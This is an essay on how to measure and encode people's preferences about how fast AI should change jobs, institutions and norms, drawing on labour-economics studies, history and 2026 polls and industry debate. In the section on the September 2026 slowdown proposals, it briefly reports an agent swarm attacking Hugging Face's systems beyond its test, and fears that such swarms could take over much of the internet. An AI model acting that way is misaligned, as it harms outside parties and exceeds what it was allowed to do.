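# Eliciting and encoding human preferences about how fast AI should change society

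## What it means to have a preference about pace

A pacing preference is a preference about how fast artificial intelligence should change people's work, institutions and customs, holding fixed where the change ends. Suppose two societies each have ten million workers, three million of whom do work that AI systems will take over. Both societies end up with the same jobs, incomes and laws, but one gets there in 5 years and the other in 20. Anyone who would rather live through one transition than the other, whether the faster or the slower, has a pacing preference.

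A person with a preference about pace ranks the paths a change could take. If x(t) is the share of the change that is complete after t years, every path starts at 0 and ends at 1, and the transition length is the number of years in between. People who dread the outcome of a change will also ask for delay, so it is easy to mistake their dislike of the outcome for a preference about pace. A fair test is whether they would still want the slower path if they were sure they would like the outcome. Slowing a change also differs from postponing it. A society could wait 15 years and then make the whole change in 5, finishing in the same year as one that spread the change over 20, but its people would have a long warning followed by a very rough few years.

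Economists use "preference" in a thin sense: to prefer A to B is to rank A above B, whatever the motive. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. A very simple one for paths adds up, year by year, the benefit of the change completed so far, and subtracts a cost for how much changed during that year:

U = Σ [ b·x(t) − k·(x(t) − x(t−1))² ]

Here b is the value of one year of the full benefits and k is the weight the person puts on speed. Suppose both societies change at a steady rate, and count benefits and losses over 20 years. The fast society gets the equivalent of 18 years of full benefits and the slow one gets 10.5, so the slow one gives up 7.5b. The loss from speed is 0.2k on the fast path and 0.05k on the slow one, a reduction of 0.15k. This person therefore prefers the 20-year path only if k is more than 50 times b. Slowing down reduces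 the loss because each year's change is squared. If the loss were proportional to the size of the change, both societies would lose the same total. For questions of pace, an adjustment cost is a loss caused by the speed of a change, so making the same change more slowly would reduce it.

People don't know their own b and k. Elicitation means finding out what people prefer, by asking them or by watching what they do. Encoding means turning that preference into an objective, limit or written rule that a system or institution follows. For example, a company could encode a pacing preference by instructing its planning software never to automate more than a tenth of a department's jobs in one year, though that may be a bad rule.

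### Capability, deployment and social pace

"How fast AI is moving" can refer to three speeds. Capability pace is how fast AI systems become more capable. Deployment pace is how fast firms, governments and people put AI to use. Social pace is how fast jobs, institutions and norms change as a result.

AI capability, its deployment and society can each change while the other two stay much the same. Suppose developers release a much better model every few months, but security rules limit a national tax office to an old one on a handful of desks. Capability improves quickly while the office stays as it was. If developers then release nothing for two years, the office might put the old model on every desk, where inspectors use it to clear a backlog. Deployment has increased, but the models, the jobs and the tax code are the same. Even if both the models and their use were frozen, the office might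 cancel its trainee intake because it expects to automate later. The local college might then close its accounting course and parents stop recommending tax work as a safe career, all because of what people expect AI to do. Slower capability progress therefore doesn't guarantee slower change at work, since employers may spend years putting the models they already have to use.

Social pace is the speed most people live with, and it needs a measure before anyone can state a preference about it precisely. For jobs, a usable one is the share of workers displaced in a year. Displacement means losing a job because the employer no longer needs the work from that worker, so it leaves out people who retire. That makes the measure more sensitive to speed than one might expect. Go back to the three million jobs, and suppose that careers last 40 years, that the workers' ages are evenly spread, and that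 employers stop hiring into these jobs and keep the oldest staff until they retire. Then 75,000 people a year leave by retirement. Over 20 years retirement accounts for half the three million, and employers dismiss the other half at 75,000 a year, which is 0.75% of the workforce. Over 5 years retirement takes care of only 375,000, and employers dismiss 525,000 a year, or 5.25%. A transition four times as fast displaces workers at seven times the rate. (A national figure can still mislead. If the 0.75% all live in a few towns, those towns have a fast transition whatever the average.)

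For institutions, one can divide the time it takes to make a rule by the time between the changes the rule must cover. If a legislature needs four years to pass a law and the technology changes in some relevant way every year, the ratio is 4, and the law is out of date on the day it takes effect. If the ratio is below 1, the rule is ready before the next change. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described a high ratio in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Four years earlier, AI models could hardly program, and by mid-2026 they wrote most of the software at the largest AI developers, while Congress can take several years to act. Legislating earlier would not necessarily have solved this, because on Amodei's account the form of the risks was still unclear in 2023 and 2024, and a law written then could easily have created pointless duties and missed the real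 dangers. A government can lower the ratio either by slowing the technology or by making rules faster.

For norms, pace can be measured as the number of years a practice, such as letting an AI agent answer messages from friends, takes to go from rare to ordinary, say from one person in ten to one in two. These cut-offs are arbitrary, so researchers should fix them before looking at the data. Use is also a poor guide to approval, because a practice can become ordinary even while most people who follow it resent it.

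### Why people want slower change

Imagine an insurer that plans to hand the work of its 400-person claims department to an AI system within a year. Most of the staff say this is too fast, though they may have very little else in common.

A 30-year-old claims handler who is halfway through a nursing course wants time to prepare. She needs an early and reliable date for when her department will close. If the firm gives her two years' notice, she may not care that the department then closes in a single afternoon.

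Advance notice helps a colleague much less if the worry is that 400 people will apply for the same few openings in the same month and sell their houses in the same town. This harm comes from everyone moving at once, so it is an adjustment cost in the strict sense, and a cap on departures per year would reduce it.

Another employee, aged 57, turned down other jobs and took on a mortgage because the firm had led him to expect work until retirement. He objects that the change is unfair to people who planned their lives under the old conditions. Recruits who joined last month, knowing what was coming, cannot make the same complaint. The firm could address it by exempting long-serving staff, or possibly through compensation, which means giving payments or services to people who lose from a change instead of slowing it.

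Some of the staff mainly want a say, and they care about time only because consultation takes time. They would still object to a ten-year plan imposed from above, but not to a one-year plan they had voted for.

Some people want slower change because they are attached to what exists, such as the regular callers, the office, or a craft they are good at. Slower change gives them more years of it, but they still lose it eventually, so part of this preference is about where the change leads rather than its pace. This reason is also the hardest to distinguish from status quo bias, which is favouring the present state only because it is the present state. Someone who can say what is good about the old arrangement, and would have chosen it even if it had been the new one, is probably not showing this bias.

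The reason people want slower change determines what to encode. Suppose the insurer's managers pass on only the word "slower" to an AI system that plans the rollout, and the system spreads the 400 dismissals evenly over three years, choosing names month by month. This eases the crowding in the local job market, but the nursing student still does not know her date, the man of 57 loses his job at 59, and nobody has had a vote. These four concerns call for different rules, respectively a yearly cap, a notice period, an exemption and a ballot. A survey that doesn't ask why people want slower change gives no basis for choosing among them. Many people tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but that answer doesn't include their reasons either. Reasons also determine when a rule should lapse. Keeping the department open no longer helps the student once she has qualified, while people who want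 a say will want one in every new plan.

### Polanyi on the rate of change, Ogburn on lag

The distinction between where a change leads and how fast it happens is much older than AI. Karl Polanyi, an Austro-Hungarian economist and sociologist, made it central to *The Great Transformation* (1944), a history of how market economies arose and how they affected people. According to CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025), an essay from a research centre in Ottawa, Polanyi held that changes of direction, such as from feudalism to capitalism, are rare, and that the pressing question is usually how to control the rate. He admired an English document from the early 1600s, when people were fighting over enclosure, the fencing of common land for private farming. The document proposed letting the poor man keep his "habitation" without hindering the gentleman's "improvement". Polanyi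 thought good statesmanship meant managing rapid change so as to accommodate the losers as far as possible.

Polanyi's evidence is how people responded to abrupt change. When England created a labour market in which workers who refused its terms faced starvation, he wrote that protective reactions set in "almost instantly, and without any prior change in opinion". Later in the century, cheap grain transport between continents disrupted the lives of tens of millions of people in rural Europe. Germany had free trade when the depression of 1873–86 began, but had adopted protective tariffs and social insurance by the time it ended. Polanyi thought it absurd to expect a community to be indifferent to unemployment and people having to change occupations just because the long-run economic effects might be negligible.

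That last remark is close to a definition of a pacing preference, since it concedes the long-run result but holds that people still mind the transition. The history is weaker evidence for such a preference than it seems. Workers threatened with hunger and farmers undercut by imports also had good reason to oppose the end result, and a tariff can block a change as well as slow it down. The change brought gains too. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* points out that Polanyi himself recognised an "almost miraculous improvement" in production during the same century.

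In a 1922 book, the Chicago sociologist William Ogburn approached the question through "cultural lag", his term for the gap that opens when tools and machines change before the laws and customs around them do. Allport's 1924 review, *Social Change*, gives the family as an example. The move from farming to industry caused maladjustments that lasted until compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labor laws had developed. Ogburn also applied the idea to machines and jobs, and Kim and Solovey (2022), in *'The Machine Takes Our Jobs Away'*, find that his views on technological unemployment were closely connected with it.

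Critics objected that the concept is subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that it lasted because it let social scientists take sides on social issues while appearing to measure something. The objection has force, because calling a law late requires a view of where the law should be by now. The ratio of rule-making time to time between changes has some of the same problem, because somebody has to judge which changes a rule must cover. Even when everyone agrees on a lag, they still have to decide whether to speed up the law or slow down the technology.

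### The call for slower development in September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they favoured slowing their own technology. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) traces this agreement to an Anthropic researcher who resigned with a dire warning about the dangers to humanity. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the most detailed proposal, which is about capability pace: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

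The argument is mainly about safety. Amodei said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that was not part of the test the agents were meant to be taking, and worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The plan is to pace AI development without halting it, in three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside each company, setting common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

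In the terms used above, this is a wish for time to prepare, and Amodei rightly asks what the extra time would be used for. He argues that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because there was no good answer, as the models were too weak to learn much from. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk. He says much less about public choice. He writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and that slower progress would allow more time for "the necessary public deliberations". The three steps give work to evaluators, companies and governments, but none of them is a procedure for finding out what pace the public would choose.

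*Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that several rivals agreed, but with differences. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that this was worth the sacrifice. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction and had his own plan for a standards body, probably funded by industry. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but said that a handful of entities must not control it, and asked for broad representation across countries and fields.

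Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. Huamani reports him saying that each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safe training requires, and faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that most AI developers use, said that market forces were enough, that no new laws were necessary, and that companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This argument depends on whether a company that goes too fast bears the consequences of the harm it causes. It sometimes does when its product injures users. But the argument barely applies to the pace of social change, because a worker generally cannot sue an AI developer over an employer's decision to automate in one year instead of five.

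Governments were also unenthusiastic. The obstacles Huamani and Chan list include President Trump's pushback, the profit motive, and a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The proposals rely on coordination because of this kind of competition. Anthropic had earlier said that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the "wider deliberative process" that is missing. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats this passage but doubts that Amodei's measures match the risk.

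Other critics accepted that the race was dangerous but objected to who would set its speed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that every proposal on the list would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have power only because the state requires them and can impose fines, and that evaluators paid a fraction of what the staff earned would end up applying for jobs at the company they were checking. Amodei's essay does ask governments to make evaluators compulsory elsewhere, and in November *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require them and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, so the charge that he wanted the industry to regulate itself is too strong. Karpf's point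 about pay would still apply under a legal mandate, unless the law also settled who employs the evaluators.

The November essay also says that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, and that the aim is to "slow down enough" to get through safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this is too little, because Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and the safety standard it hopes others will copy remains "woefully inadequate".

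## What fast change has done to workers, institutions and norms

Most of the argument over those proposals was about catastrophe, but fast change also affects jobs and customs. The best evidence on those effects comes from layoffs, factory closures and machines that came long before AI. Anyone who writes a survey on how fast AI should change society needs this evidence first, because they have to tell respondents what a fast change would do to them. The figures on pay are the most reliable, because tax and insurance offices record people's earnings for decades.

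### What displaced workers lose

Western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment in the 1980s while the east of the state grew. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used state records to follow the quarterly pay of one in twenty employees from 1974 to 1986. Among people who had worked for the same firm since at least 1974, they compared 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Firms may dismiss their weakest staff, who would have earned less anyway, so they looked separately at mass layoffs, in which the firm had shrunk by more than 30% from its late-1970s peak, because a firm that sheds that many people is probably losing good workers too.

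Six years after a mass layoff, these workers still earned 25% less than they could have expected, and the gap hardly narrowed after the third year. Their pay had started falling about three years before they left. People who left healthier firms lost about half as much at first and recovered within three to five years. In the 1993 published version, Jacobson and colleagues report that the losses depended only slightly on age and sex, and more on the worker's next job. Factory workers who took another manufacturing job, even in a different industry, lost about a fifth of their pay, while those who left manufacturing lost 38%.

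The 25% could be too low or too high. The sample includes only people with some earnings in every calendar year, so it misses anyone who stopped working altogether. But the comparison group kept their jobs through 1986, which most people can't count on doing.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that men laid off in a recession lost more earnings than men laid off in an expansion. They used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or under who had at least three years in the job and lost it when a firm of 50 or more people shrank by at least 30%. Men who lost their jobs in an expansion earned 25% less in the first year than similar men who kept theirs, and still about 10% less 10 to 20 years later. For those who lost their jobs in a recession, the gap was 39% in the first year and 15 to 20% after a decade or two. Over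 20 years, with later years discounted at 5% a year, the losses added up to 1.4 years of previous pay when national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years when it was above 8%.

Part of the reason the losses last so long seems to be that the workers' old occupations come to require new skills. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how much employers had raised their requirements for computer and software skills in each occupation. They attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lack the new skills can't return to their old occupation, so they move to one where their skills are still useful but the pay is lower. They found that these switchers account for the larger losses in the occupations that changed most.

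The workers in these data lost their jobs for many reasons, and technology made it harder for them to get back to where they had been, so the 45% is not the share of job losses that technology caused. Their occupations were not dying out either. Braxton and Taska's (2022) *Online Appendix* shows that the occupations with the biggest rise in computer requirements between 2007 and 2017 neither grew nor shrank on average as a share of employment, and that pay in them grew faster than elsewhere. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, reports something similar after matching the text of patents to the tasks in people's jobs. Technologies that help workers do their jobs raise employment and total pay in an occupation, but they tend to be followed by losses for the older and better-paid people already in it. An occupation can therefore look healthy in the national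 statistics while many of the people who were in it ten years ago are worse off.

### Towns and newcomers recover better than the workers

The same thing happened to whole towns after China opened its economy. China's share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 3.1% in 1991 to 17.6% in 2015. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compared American local labour markets that had made the same goods as China with markets that hadn't. The surge levelled off around 2010, but the markets that had made the same goods still had lower employment rates and lower income per head in 2019. Fewer people moved away than economists had expected. Only immigrants and native-born people aged 25 to 39 left in noticeable numbers, and most of the factory job losses left people without work. Of the affected places, those with few college graduates did worst.

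In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used census and payroll records from 2000 to 2019 to follow individual workers as well as places. After 2010, the exposed places gained more service jobs than they had lost in factories, but most of the former factory workers did not get these jobs. Autor and colleagues trace the recovery almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, many of them poorly paid, in restaurants, shops, clinics and schools. The share of residents with a job fell even as the number of jobs rose, because the exposed places also kept more of their people, including older ones who no longer worked. This is why employment rates could still be down in 2019 in one paper while jobs recovered in the other.

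The automation of telephone operators' work is a closer match for AI, because a machine took over one job. In 1920 operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. Over the next twenty years AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, installed dial equipment that let callers connect their own calls. In most towns and smaller cities every subscriber switched to dial at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company archives and local newspapers to collect the switch dates for 2,846 places with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80% right after the switch, and nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in those places disappeared permanently.

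Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace the operators across censuses, even when the women had married and changed their names. Ten years later, women who had been operators in a city that switched were less likely to be working than operators elsewhere, and those who worked tended to be in lower-paying occupations. The effects were largest for women over 25. Yet girls who grew up in the same cities and reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as they would have been without it. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses, often in businesses that had never employed such workers before. This recovery was weaker in factory towns and during the Great Depression.

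An accurate survey scenario needs to include at least two people, one already doing the work and one who will start work later. A survey that describes only "the effect on jobs" will seem too pessimistic to a 16-year-old and too optimistic to a 45-year-old claims handler.

### Getting used to it

Hedonic adaptation is the return of reported wellbeing towards its earlier level after a good or bad event. In its strongest form, the theory holds that each person has a fixed set point of happiness and that events move them away from it only for a while. If that were true of losing work, a fast transition would mean a few bad years followed by a return to normal, and much of the case for slowing it down on grounds of wellbeing would disappear. (People also misjudge how well they will adapt, which is a problem for anyone who relies on their answers.)

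*Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) tested the theory that life satisfaction returns to its old level after such a setback, using data on more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. The survey questioned the same people every year, so the researchers could compare each person's satisfaction before, during and after a spell of unemployment. Satisfaction fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale. It then moved back towards its old level but, on average, did not fully recover, even after people had found new jobs.

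*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty years of German data to look at marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child, layoff and unemployment. The data were consistent with people adapting completely to all of these events, including widowhood, except unemployment. Unemployed men showed little sign of adapting. The group of widows was too small to rule out a modest lasting effect, but that alone is unlikely to explain the contrast with unemployment.

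People get over layoffs but not unemployment, which is a condition that may follow a layoff. Someone who loses a job in March and starts another in May has been laid off but hardly unemployed. The difference in recovery is probably the most useful finding in the wellbeing literature for questions of pace, because the number of people who lose their jobs at the same time can affect how long each of them stays out of work. It suggests that survey scenarios should include how long people would be without work, as well as how many would lose their jobs.

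The evidence is less clear on whether people get used to unemployment itself. *Scarring* (Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey, 1999) found that people who had been out of work more in the past were less satisfied overall, but that a new spell of unemployment hurt them less. Lucas and colleagues did not find that past unemployment made a new spell hurt less. These studies all use German data, so they provide little evidence about countries with less generous benefits, where losing a job may hurt more.

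Clark and colleagues also found that satisfaction starts to change before the event. Pennsylvania's workers were also earning less long before they left their jobs. Slower change with more warning gives people time to prepare, but some will spend that time worrying or working reduced hours, and a scenario that offers ten years' notice should mention these drawbacks.

### Speed or size?

These studies all compare people who were affected by a change with people who weren't, so they measure the harm of losing a job. To measure how that harm depends on the speed of the transition, researchers would need to observe the same change at two speeds. Nobody has run that experiment, so the evidence has to come from comparisons that partly resemble it.

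Davis and von Wachter's estimates come closest. Men laid off when unemployment was 9% lost 26% of their previous pay in the third year, compared with 18% for those laid off when it was 5%. Competition among the many people looking for work may explain only part of this difference. Employers also hire less in a recession because customers spend less, whereas firms could adopt AI very quickly during a boom. Some of the extra loss may also reflect who was dismissed, since Davis and von Wachter note that long service protected men much less in the deep downturn of the early 1980s.

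They also ran a check that bears on pace, though they don't discuss the connection. When they counted only firms that had shrunk by at least 80%, instead of 30%, the losses were about the same. The size of the cuts at a man's own employer apparently made little difference to his losses, while the state of the job market around him made a lot. If that carries over to AI, one company that spreads its layoffs over three years does little for its workers when every other employer in town is also cutting staff.

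Crowding also explains only part of the loss. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that long-term losses would have been just 30% smaller if all of Pennsylvania had had a job market as strong as Philadelphia's. Davis and von Wachter's totals suggest a larger difference, with losses in the best job markets about half those in the worst. On either estimate, long-serving workers who lose their jobs still lose a great deal, even when change is gradual.

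A slower transition can also displace fewer people, because more of the workers whose jobs disappear will retire first. In the earlier example of three million jobs, employers dismiss 1.5 million people if the transition takes 20 years and about 2.6 million if it takes 5. Suppose the slow transition leaves unemployment below 6% and the fast one pushes it above 8%, and that each displaced worker loses as much as Davis and von Wachter's men did at those unemployment rates. The slow transition then costs displaced workers 2.1 million years of pay and the fast one about 7.4 million, 3.5 times as much. The doubtful assumption is that each person's loss doubles in the fast transition. If the loss per person were the same at both speeds, the fast transition would cost 1.75 times as much.

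The decline of American coal mining shows that job losses can do lasting harm even when they are gradual. Coal mining employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 151,200 in 1990 and 80,400 in 2000, and Autor, Dorn and Hanson used this decline to test whether the China shock was unusual. Although the decline was much slower than a factory closure, coal districts still had lower employment rates more than 25 years after it began. Few people left, and most of those who did left late. The effects were smaller than those of Chinese competition, which might be because coal declined more slowly, or equally because the China shock was so much larger. Autor, Dorn and Hanson attribute the concentration of job losses in time to both the speed of China's rise and the immense size of its economy, and their method can't separate the two.

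Braxton and Taska's measure also can't separate the speed of change from its size. It measures how much an occupation's skill requirements changed between 2007 and 2017, and over a fixed ten years a bigger change is also a faster one.

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone operators' work completely, though inventors had mechanical switching in the 1880s. By any national measure this was one of the slowest automations on record, but for an operator in a small city the switch usually happened overnight. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that the workers with the least time to adjust, who were also the most invested in the job, suffered most. That is plausible, but the women over 25 differed from the teenagers in other ways too, and small cities typically switched all at once, which leaves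 few gradual switches for comparison. Big cities often converted one exchange at a time. Following their operators as well would be about as good a test of the effects of speed as history is likely to offer, but the study of individual operators covers only the smaller places.

Survey designers can truthfully tell people that displacement is expensive for workers, that it is more expensive when jobs are scarce, and that a slower transition would displace fewer workers. They can't say how much better off the average displaced worker would be if the change took 20 years instead of 5, because nobody knows.

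### Technological unemployment, and AI so far

Displacement happens to individual people, while technological unemployment is a condition of the whole economy, in which people are out of work because machines have taken over tasks faster than employers have found new ones for them. The operators show that a country can have a lot of displacement with little technological unemployment.

The English economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery benefited everyone in the end. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* saying that he had changed his mind, and that replacing labour with machines was often very harmful to workers. He argued that an owner who puts money into a machine may have less left to pay wages, so profits can rise while employment falls. Readers often forget his qualification near the end of the chapter, which limits this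 argument to fast change. He had supposed for the sake of argument that the new machine was discovered suddenly and used everywhere. In truth, he wrote, "these discoveries are gradual", and mostly affect where new savings go instead of pulling money out of existing jobs.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes made speed part of the definition of technological unemployment, which he described as the result of ways to save labour "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". He thought it would be a "temporary phase of maladjustment". On this definition, it could be cured by either slowing the saving of labour or creating new work faster. The definition leaves open what happens if machines learn the new work as quickly as people invent it. Keynes had no need to worry about that in 1930, but it is the main reason to doubt that the past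 is a guide to AI.

Economists have so far detected little unemployment caused by AI. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Many used chatbots with their employers' encouragement, but the effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than a percent or two. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among American workers in the most exposed occupations.

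Young people may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Massenkoff and McCrory also saw signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. AI is not the only possible cause, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for shocks that hit a whole firm, which makes these other explanations less likely but does not rule them out.

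If the effect is real, it is the reverse of what happened to the operators, where the change hurt existing workers but not the younger women who came after them. It is also what a fairly slow transition looks like, because a firm that shrinks a department by not replacing people who leave keeps its current staff but hires fewer newcomers. The measure of social pace suggested earlier, the share of workers displaced each year, would miss this completely because it doesn't count graduates who were never hired. None of these figures extends into the second half of 2026, so they mostly describe the effects of weaker AI systems that employers were still learning to use.

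### Institutions and norms

Institutions also have to help workers through fast change. The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme of aid for people who lose their jobs to imports, nearly forty years before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that government payments replaced only a small part of the income lost in places exposed to import competition, and that most of the increase in payments came through Social Security and Medicare. Passing a law early is evidently not enough if the agency responsible can't find the workers and pay them.

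An institution that controls its own rules can move much faster. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before journals publish them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152. The increase suggests that an institution can change a rule quickly without regaining control of its workload, but it doesn't prove the cap failed. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, and a limit of two a month doesn't affect the many authors who post one.

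By contrast, rules on autonomous weapons have been slow to develop. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion at the United Nations in Geneva, governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. If such weapons change in some important way every three years, the ratio of rule-making time to time between changes is already 5, counting the 13 years of talks and the two for drafting. Slowing the technology might not produce a treaty if governments don't want one. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding agreement.

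Students, by contrast, reacted within a couple of admission rounds. Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so students were choosing other subjects. This resembles the local college in the tax office example, where people change course because of what they expect AI to do. It shows that young people can adapt quickly, as they did after the telephone exchanges switched to dial. The figures don't show that AI caused the fall, which is the press's interpretation, or that the students who left computing in 2026 were right about the job market of 2030. If too many left, employers could end up short of programmers.

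Norms are the hardest to judge, because there is seldom an earlier measurement. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. On the earlier yardstick, which runs from one person in ten to one in two, companionship is more than halfway through the range and advice is past the end of it. Measuring how fast either is spreading would take at least one more survey. The young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the others, which could mean that AI makes them lonely or that lonely people turn to AI. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person.

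## Asking people directly whether change is too fast

The simplest way to find out what pace people want is to ask them whether the current one is too fast, about right or too slow. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the US and 8% said too slowly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 27% thought the pace was about right. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too quickly, at 76% versus 54% (Labow, 2026).

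Other pollsters found similar majorities earlier in the year. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, and *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports a Fox News poll of voters. YouGov (2026) asked about pace three times between May and July in its polls with The Economist.

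| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these | Too fast, among those who chose one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealClearPolling (Fox News, January) | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Gottfried and colleagues (Pew, February) | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov (9–11 May) | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov (29 May–1 June) | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov (25–27 July) | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
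| Labow (AP-NORC, September) | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

The share of people saying "too fast" fell six points between two YouGov polls three weeks apart in May, probably because the answer options changed. The early May answers add up to 100%, so people apparently couldn't say they were unsure, while 12% gave none of the three answers in the next poll. Among those who did choose one, the share saying "too fast" was slightly higher the second time. Pew offered "not sure" and 16% chose it. When pollsters leave that option out, many of these people presumably guess, and their guesses are counted as opinions.

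Pollsters also ask about different kinds of pace. According to Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, Fox asked whether the "use" of AI was moving too quickly, which concerns deployment pace. Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, which sounds more like capability pace. Fox got the smallest majority, perhaps because people mind the spread of AI less than its growing abilities, or perhaps because Fox polled voters while Pew polled all adults. None of these pollsters asked about social pace.

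The pollsters also didn't say what people should compare the pace with. One person might compare it with last year's pace, while another might think about how many layoffs their town could absorb. This is a guess, but AP-NORC's mention of the US may have made some people think of China, which would help explain why 8% said "too slowly" when Pew and YouGov never got more than 2%.

Differences between groups are much less reliable than the overall majority. In early May, YouGov found that 79% of people aged 65 or over said "too fast", against 64% of those under 30. But Fortune reports that in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 9 points in early May, 5 at the end of the month, 12 in July and 22 in September. The increase could be the start of a partisan divide, since President Trump had publicly opposed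 a slowdown by the time of the AP-NORC report. It could also come from the change of pollster and the smaller number of people in each group.

### Adding a price and a reason

The "too fast" question doesn't mention any downside of slower progress. A 2025 Harris poll for the news site Axios did mention one. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77% thought companies should take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted companies to work quickly, even if they made mistakes. Mentioning the delay improves the question, but the wording also links slow work with avoiding errors and fast work with making them. People who think the present pace is fine may therefore choose "slowly" just because they dislike mistakes.

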